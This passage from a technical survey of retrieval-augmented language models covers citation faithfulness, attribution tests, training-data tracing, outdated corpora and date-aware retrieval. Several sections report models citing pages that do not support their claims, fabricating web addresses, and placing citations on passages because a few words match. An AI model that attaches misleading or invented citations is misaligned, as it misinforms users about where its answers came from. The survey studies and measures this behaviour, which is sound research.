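More recent systems search the live web, and their citations often fail the same kind of check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with citations on research questions. A program then opened each cited page, and another language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% supported the claims. The lowest score among all 14 models was 24%.

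The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant to cite. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

Support got worse as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them.

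Some citations point to sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 10.7% of the web addresses in two research agents' answers were fabricated, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. A fixed corpus makes this problem easy to solve, because a program can reject any citation to a passage that the search didn't return.

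### Retrieval utility

The simplest test of cause is to take the passage away. Guu and colleagues do this with REALM's empty null document. They define the retrieval utility of passage z for an input x with the correct answer y as

RU(z | x) = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | ∅, x)

where ∅ is the null document. Suppose the reader gives the answer a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.2 with the null document. With natural logarithms, the utility is log(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 1.10, so the passage made a large difference. If the reader gives the answer 0.55 with the null document, the utility is only log(0.6 ÷ 0.55) = 0.09. The passage may support the answer equally well in both cases, but in the second the weights already held it.

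Utility can also be negative if the passage is irrelevant or the reader doesn't need one. During REALM's pretraining, average utility rose steadily, and it predicted question-answering accuracy better than the overall log-likelihood did.

REALM reads one passage at a time, which makes the comparison simple. When a model reads several together, removing them one by one can be misleading. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.6 with both, 0.58 with either one and 0.2 with neither. Removing one passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.03, so each appears to contribute almost nothing, even though removing both lowers it by 1.10.

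kNN-LM is a rare case in which the arithmetic gives a direct answer. In the Anzac Day example, the word "honour" had a blended probability of 0.27, and the neighbours' vote supplied 0.25 of that. A reader network mixes passages and weights in every layer, so there is no such sum to split up.

### Replacing a fact in the passage

Instead of removing a passage, researchers can change what it says. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with numbers, mostly years:

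1. Find a number that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
3. Ask the question again.

The model relied on the passages if it now gives the false number, and on its weights if it repeats the original. Abbas and colleagues discarded cases where the answer contained both numbers or neither.

On ASQA questions, the share of answers that came from the model's weights ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of five open Qwen2.5 models (500 million parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%. The four models with 3 billion or more parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers that came from their weights, about as often as to their other answers. The passages had been edited, so those citations pointed to text that gave a different number from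 the answer.

These rates depend on how far the new number is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the rate was 4.6% when a year was moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may read a passage, find a date absurd and fall back on its weights, so large edits probably overstate how often it ignores an ordinary passage. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both numbers and objected that the source looked wrong. If larger models notice the edits more often, the test will become harder to interpret.

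Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore have 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be using its weights. Correcting this oversight roughly halved the measured rates of answering from the weights.

### What decides where a citation goes

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations, rather than the answers, of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. When the phrase recurred in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the search had returned that passage but the first answer hadn't cited it, 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random passage.

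Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and, as a control, also ran the same passages without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

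The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, because all of them had a citation before the planting. Between 79% and 90% still had one afterwards. For passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero, and planting words made the model cite them for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 2.9% on one set based on web pages.

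Those rates are far below 57%, and the control can't explain the gap because it subtracts nothing here. The models, prompts and scoring rules all differ between the two studies. One weakness of the test is that a passage about the Joker containing the words "Heath Ledger plays the" does support the answer a little, so citing it isn't plainly wrong. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage even when a much better one is available, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

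van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. An important early step was matching a name in the question, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

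The experiments also changed the citations while leaving the answers almost unchanged. Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. The experiments used short questions with a fixed structure, and citing may work differently in longer answers. Still, the results suggest that the process that triggers a citation in this model can run alongside the one that produces the answer, instead of following from it.

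Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. Two of them misplaced citations about as often as the original model, and the third did slightly worse. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

### Colouring RETRO's output

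RETRO doesn't write citations, but it records the neighbours it retrieves. Borgeaud and colleagues argue that this makes its output easier to interpret, because people can inspect the neighbours or change them. They printed samples that colour each token by the length of the run it shares with the previous chunk's neighbours, from no tokens to five or more.

In the *Hamlet* sample, the colours mark whole speeches as matches. The run without retrieval produced no such speeches, which confirms that the retrieved neighbours caused them.

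The other main sample begins "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers." Without retrieval, the model soon moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. With retrieval, it stayed on beavers, so the neighbours evidently influenced the text. But it is much harder to trace individual sentences. Two chunks after the prompt, the model wrote "They use their flat tails to steer when they are swimming". One of the prompt's neighbours says that beavers' "broad tails act like rudders for steering". If the idea came from there, the colours miss it for two reasons:

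- The sentence is a paraphrase, so it has almost no words in common with the neighbour.
- The neighbour belongs to an earlier chunk. The colours compare each chunk only with the neighbours that it attends to directly, but information from earlier neighbours also reaches it through ordinary attention.

An idea that appears in a retrieved passage may equally have come from the model's weights. RETRO's datastore consists largely of the text it trained on, so even an exact match doesn't show whether the model copied a sentence from the retrieved passages or had memorised it. SILO avoids this ambiguity because its weights were not trained on the text in its datastore.

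Colour is also a poor guide to whether a neighbour supports the output. In the beaver sample, beavers "gnaw at rocks" where the neighbour has "gnaw at trees", so the matching words are part of a false statement. Beavers' houses are also called dams in the sample, although a neighbour of the prompt contains the correct term, "lodges".

### Tracing text back to the training data

If part of an output may come from the weights, one can search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, covering 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens).

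The tool relies on a sorted list of every position in the training data, arranged alphabetically by the text that follows. A phrase's occurrences are all next to each other in this list, so the program can find them without reading the whole collection. It works in four steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those made of the rarest words, up to one for every 20 tokens of output.
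3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by their similarity to the question and answer, using BM25.

The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", users could open the training documents that contain the same words and check where they came from.

OLMoTrace searches for matching documents after the model writes, so unlike RETRO's search, which comes before, it doesn't affect the output. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not evidence of what caused the output, nor a citation that supports it. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned a fact in the output from a document that words it differently.

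Small changes in wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupts the match.

Other methods try to find the training examples that caused an output, a task known as fact tracing. Influence functions use gradients to estimate each example's effect, but they take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) proposes a faster method and tests it on a benchmark in which a model learns new facts from a set of abstracts. The benchmark counts any abstract that expresses the fact as correct, so it measures whether a method finds supporting text, which may not be the text the model learned the fact from.

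### Knowing a fact and using it

The main unsolved problem is telling, in ordinary use, whether an answer came from a retrieved passage or from the model's weights when both contain it. Checking whether the passage supports the answer can't settle this, because the passage agrees with the answer either way.

Abbas and colleagues compared automatic methods on answers whose source they knew because they had edited the passages. They scored each method by how often it ranked an answer from memory as more suspect than one from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. An entailment checker averaged 51%. This is surprisingly low, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, which the checker should have detected. Three other checkers did no better, and Abbas and colleagues blame the approach rather than the checker. But the result suggests that entailment checkers are also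 bad at spotting a changed number.

Removing one passage at a time scored about 61%. The best methods scored 79% by comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, much as retrieval utility does. But these methods mostly detect whether the number is stored in the model's weights. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen could produce the number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. A low retrieval utility, such as the 0.09 in the second example, is therefore evidence only that the model could have answered from memory.

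The methods aren't accurate enough for a working system. When Abbas and colleagues used their detector to flag suspect citations, fewer than half of its flags were right at any setting. The detector also needs the probabilities the model gives each token when it doesn't have the passages, which companies with closed models don't expose. Replacing a value works only if the answer contains one. About 70% of answers to ASQA's factual questions had a suitable number, compared with 16.5% of the longer explanations in another set, so the method can't yet test most explanations of why something happened.

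## Outdated corpora and how they are updated

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is old. Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022, and Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that relies on text from 2025 would name Argentina as the current champion, whether it retrieves that text or learned it in training. This is corpus staleness, a mismatch between what the corpus contains and what is now true. It differs from the index staleness that REALM addresses, in which the text is fine but its embeddings lag behind the retriever.

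The designers of retrieval models promised a simple cure, which is to replace the corpus and leave the network alone.

### Swapping one Wikipedia for another

After pretraining REALM with Wikipedia from December 2018, Guu and colleagues switched its corpus to the January 2020 version without further training. They asked the model to fill the gap in "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver". Wikipedia had no page on the company until 2019. With the new corpus, REALM's top prediction was "Lawrence", with a probability of 0.13, and its second prediction had a probability of 0.01. BERT's top prediction was "also".

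Swapping the corpus did not work for a more familiar fact. Given "___ is the prime minister of United Kingdom", REALM predicted "Thatcher" with both corpora. Thatcher left office in 1990, and the prime minister was Theresa May at the time of the first corpus and Boris Johnson at the time of the second. The wrong answer therefore came from the weights, which Guu and colleagues suggest may be because Wikipedia mentions Thatcher so often. They give only these two examples and no accuracy figure.

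Izacard and colleagues tested Atlas on fill-in questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal, then Everton). They fine-tuned it on 248 of these questions, using the answers from one of the two years, and tested it on 806 others with Wikipedia from either year as its corpus.

| Fine-tuned on answers from | Wikipedia searched | Gave the 2017 answer | Gave the 2020 answer |
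|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

Most of the answers changed when the older corpus was replaced with the newer one, or the newer with the older. Without retrieval, T5 with 11 billion parameters answered at most 12.1% of the questions correctly for either year.

In the second row, though, Atlas still gave the outdated answer to 10.2% of the questions. The figure is 3.5% in the fourth row, which uses the same questions and the same Wikipedia. Only the 248 fine-tuning examples differ, so they seem to account for about two thirds of the outdated answers. T5 showed a similar effect, giving 12.1% of the 2017 answers after fine-tuning on answers from 2017 but only 4.8% after fine-tuning on answers from 2020. An owner who replaces the corpus would benefit from replacing the fine-tuning answers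 too, which here raised accuracy from 53.1% to 60.5%.

### RETRO on articles from the future

Borgeaud and colleagues tested how well RETRO handles text newer than its datastore. They used 23 Wikipedia articles that editors had written or heavily revised in September 2021, months after the researchers had collected their data. The articles covered subjects such as Hurricane Ida and the tennis player Emma Raducanu. Retrieval lowered bits per byte from 0.85 to 0.79 for the smallest model and from 0.65 to 0.61 for the largest. Those are reductions of 6% to 7%, compared with 15% to 16% on C4. The articles have almost no overlap with the datastore, so these results are probably a fairer estimate of how much retrieval helps on new text.

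New articles contain many old facts, which an old datastore can supply. For example, the article on the Tokyo Paralympics includes the original dates, 25 August to 6 September 2020, which also appeared in the neighbours RETRO retrieved. Because of the pandemic, the Games took place a year later, from 24 August to 5 September 2021. The same neighbours could only mislead a model predicting the new dates.

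The test doesn't show that updating the datastore works, because Borgeaud and colleagues never updated it. It also doesn't show that RETRO got the news right, since the average loss can fall even if its predictions about the news are wrong.

### Weights against passage

Replacing the corpus doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may still give an outdated answer even when the retrieved passage contains the new one. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tests for such conflicts by taking a question and a passage that answers it, then replacing the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same kind. In the paper's example, the question is whom the US fought in the First World War, and the altered passage has the US declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. The model tested still answered "Germany".

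They use only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share on which it now repeats the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30. The ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or 29%.

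A T5 reader had almost exactly this ratio (29.5%) on questions from its fine-tuning set, but a ratio of 1.5% on questions whose answers were absent from that set. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the model to recite some of the answers. Larger models recited more, with the ratio on the fine-tuning questions rising from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Readers trained with worse passages also relied more on memory.

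To fix this, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, which made the training set 25% larger. The ratio on the fine-tuning questions fell to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

Giving the reader more passages also helps, but some memorised answers remain. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2% to 15% remained even after the researchers altered every passage.

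### Newer models

Today's commercial models mostly follow the text they are given, even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 PopQA questions, each preceded by a false one-sentence answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

In a second version, each model answered from memory before receiving the contradicting sentence. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. This resembles an ordinary conversation in which the user objects to an assistant's answer and the assistant then looks the question up. Well-known facts were the hardest to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the new sentence for 85% of the most obscure subjects and 54% of the most popular ones.

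The 2021 models were much more likely to stick to the old answer, and Jeripity Venkata attributes much of this to the passages. Swapping one name leaves the other details pointing to the old answer, whereas a passage written around the new answer has no such clues. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) provides evidence for this from 31 open models. Its basic prompt states something false, for instance that London is the capital of Poland, and then asks for the capital. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 points and a range of 1 to 57.

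Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models generally rely more on memory, as Longpre and colleagues had, but that the wording of the question mattered at least as much as model size. Switching from a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave its memorised answer by 95 percentage points, so a single percentage can't describe how much a model relies on its passages.

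*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the write-up of a conference keynote, reports that models are least likely to follow a contradicting passage on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a database entry and found no such effect, but the test used PopQA, which mostly asks about things that never change, such as a film's director. If the keynote's finding holds up, updating the corpus is least effective for the facts that most need updating.

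Always following the passage wouldn't be ideal either, since some passages are false. In one test, Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in the passage with a name or place. On familiar questions, the model still gave the original number at least 83% of the time, which seems like the right behavior.

### When the corpus disagrees with itself

A large datastore usually contains more than one version of a fact. MassiveDS, a 1.4-trillion-token datastore built by Shao and colleagues, contains Wikipedia from both 2018 and 2022, along with web crawls from 2019 to 2023. A search for the British prime minister could return passages that name Theresa May, Boris Johnson, Liz Truss or Rishi Sunak, each correct when it was written. Similarity search does not reliably rank the latest passage first, because the sentences are nearly identical apart from the name.

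In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm outdated documents do. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and used a small language model to find edits that changed a fact. A larger model then wrote a question for each edit, along with the current and outdated answers. Their search engine covers both old and new versions of every article. With ordinary keyword ranking, the top five results included a current article for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%.

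They then tested what the models do with a mixture. Every question came with one current passage and two irrelevant ones, and in some runs they added one outdated passage. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing 0, and a wrong answer −1. The averages, multiplied by 100, were:

| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage, most relevant first | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
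| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 88.7 | 66.2 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.5 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 73.1 | 33.8 | 4.9 | 48.3 |

The prompt gave today's date and the date of every passage, and told the models to prefer the most recent information. One outdated passage still cut every score by at least ten points, and usually by far more. Sorting the passages by date is not a general fix, because the best order depended on the model. The largest Llama model did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen did best with it last and scored close to zero with it first.

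The models gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated passages, but they tended to admit they didn't know when it returned nothing useful. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle dates better.

Correcting only some copies of an outdated statement may do little to change a model's answers. In the 2022 experiments of *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, a reader model given both altered and unaltered passages was biased towards the original answer, which was already stored in its weights.

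### Putting dates into the search

Deleting the old versions is sometimes the wrong solution. People ask about the past, and in science, medicine and law a new document usually adds to the older ones instead of replacing them. Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, keep everything and add a date score to Atlas's search. For a question asked at time t_q and a passage from time t_d, the date score is

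τ = α ÷ (t_q − t_d)

The method rescales the date scores to have the same average and spread as the similarity scores, adds the two together, and excludes any passage later than the question. For example, if someone asks on 1 January 2020 who won Wimbledon, a passage from the day of the 2019 men's final is 171 days old and one from the day of the 2018 final is 535 days old, so the newer passage gets about three times the date score before rescaling. The constant α is meant to set how much dates count, but as the formulas are written, the rescaling cancels it out. The date formula also fails for a passage from the same day as the question, because it divides by zero.

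The test corpus was 50,000 tennis results, one match per passage. Gade and Jetcheva asked the same questions about 2019 tournaments twice, dated first 2019 and then 2020. Atlas's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 41.7%, because it had been matching the year in the question with the year in the passage. With the date score, accuracy fell only from 77.8% to 72.7%. The method needs no retraining or new embeddings, but every passage in this test had a single known date. Gade and Jetcheva had first tried Wikipedia and got poor results, since its pages mix many dates with a lot of other text.

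Date scores can also push current articles out of the top results. Ouyang and colleagues ranked older articles lower in their search engine, which reduced the share of questions with an outdated article in the top five from 88% to 50%. But the share with a current article also fell, from 87% to 70%, probably because a date score lowers the rank of a months-old article even if it is still correct.

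Another option is to build dates into the embeddings. The retriever in *TempRetriever* (2025) embeds the dates of the question and the document along with their text. On two sets of questions about old newspapers, it put the right passage first 6.6% and 9.6% more often than DPR did. This method requires training a retriever and re-embedding the corpus. *TEMPS* (2026) proposes adding the time information to an existing retriever without retraining it. It argues that ordinary embeddings handle dates badly, partly because their training text contains few explicit expressions of time.

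### Adding, correcting and deleting entries

With a frozen retriever, adding a document means splitting it into pieces, embedding them and inserting them into the index, which takes little compute if the embedding model is small. The rest of the datastore does not change.

Correcting one word in the corpus can affect several database entries. RETRO stores most chunks twice, once as a chunk and once as the continuation of the chunk before, so a one-word correction usually changes two entries. If the correction makes the text longer or shorter, all the later chunks in the document shift as well. In kNN-LM, each token's key is computed from the text before it, so changing one word also changes the keys of the tokens that follow.

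Once training is over, updating the corpus takes no more work with a trained retriever than with a frozen one. Guu and colleagues switched REALM to the 2020 Wikipedia with one pass over the corpus, roughly the work of one of the 400 or so index refreshes in its pretraining. Retraining the passage encoder, perhaps to teach it new vocabulary, adds work because every stored embedding then has to be recomputed.

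Deleting an entry from the corpus is the easiest update, but the system loses the fact only if the model's weights don't also store it. This is one reason to train models to look facts up in the corpus instead of memorizing them.

Instead of editing the corpus, one can keep corrections in a separate collection for the model to search. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tests this with a two-pass BM25 search, which adds words from the first results to the query before the second pass. The search ranked the right correction first however large the collection was, but on questions that require combining two facts, the model still scored at least 64 points lower than when it read the whole corrected text. Some of that gap may reflect weak reasoning by the model. A correction to one fact often changes the answer to a question that doesn't mention that fact,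 and the model has to work out the connection itself.

### Benchmarks of changing facts

Some benchmarks put the date in the question ("Who was the President of the USA in 2023?"), and others ask about the present ("Who is the President of the USA?"). The first kind is already hard. *TEMPS* reports that the best systems for long documents scored 46% on TimeQA, a 2021 benchmark, compared with 87% for people.

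Some benchmarks go out of date themselves. Natural Questions consists of Google searches from a short period around 2018. Izacard and colleagues tested Atlas on it with five versions of Wikipedia. Atlas scored highest with the December 2018 version, at 64.0%, and scored 59.6% with the December 2021 version. One question asks when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham. The expected answer is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022, so a system that answers correctly from a newer corpus is marked wrong.

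Researchers keep benchmarks current either by having people write the questions or by generating them automatically from changes in a source such as Wikipedia. FreshQA (600 questions) and RealtimeQA (2,340) use human writers, which keeps the quality high but the number low. Of the eight benchmarks that Ouyang and colleagues compare, only GrowOVER, PAT-Questions and HoH check whether their earlier answers still hold. Only CLARK-News and HoH record the outdated answers, which researchers need to tell a stale answer from an ordinary mistake. HoH has 96,124 questions, but it follows Wikipedia month by month, so it misses anything that changes faster, such as share prices.

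### What live web search solves

Searching the live web avoids the cut-off date of a fixed corpus. An assistant that searches after the 2026 final can find Spain's win without anyone rebuilding an index. For news, there is no real alternative to live search.

Old pages are still on the web, though, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that search engines store and republish old content. The outdated pages in their study were earlier versions of the same articles, whereas real outdated pages come from many sites. It is unclear whether this makes the real ones easier or harder to spot. The model's weights are also unchanged, so it may still repeat a memorised answer or, if it controls when to search, not search at all.

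Web pages also change or disappear without notice, so a researcher trying to find out in June why a system gave a certain answer in March may no longer find the text it used. The owner of a fixed corpus can run the same search on the same text. The owner can also delete a false document from the corpus, but can only filter a false web page out of the search results.
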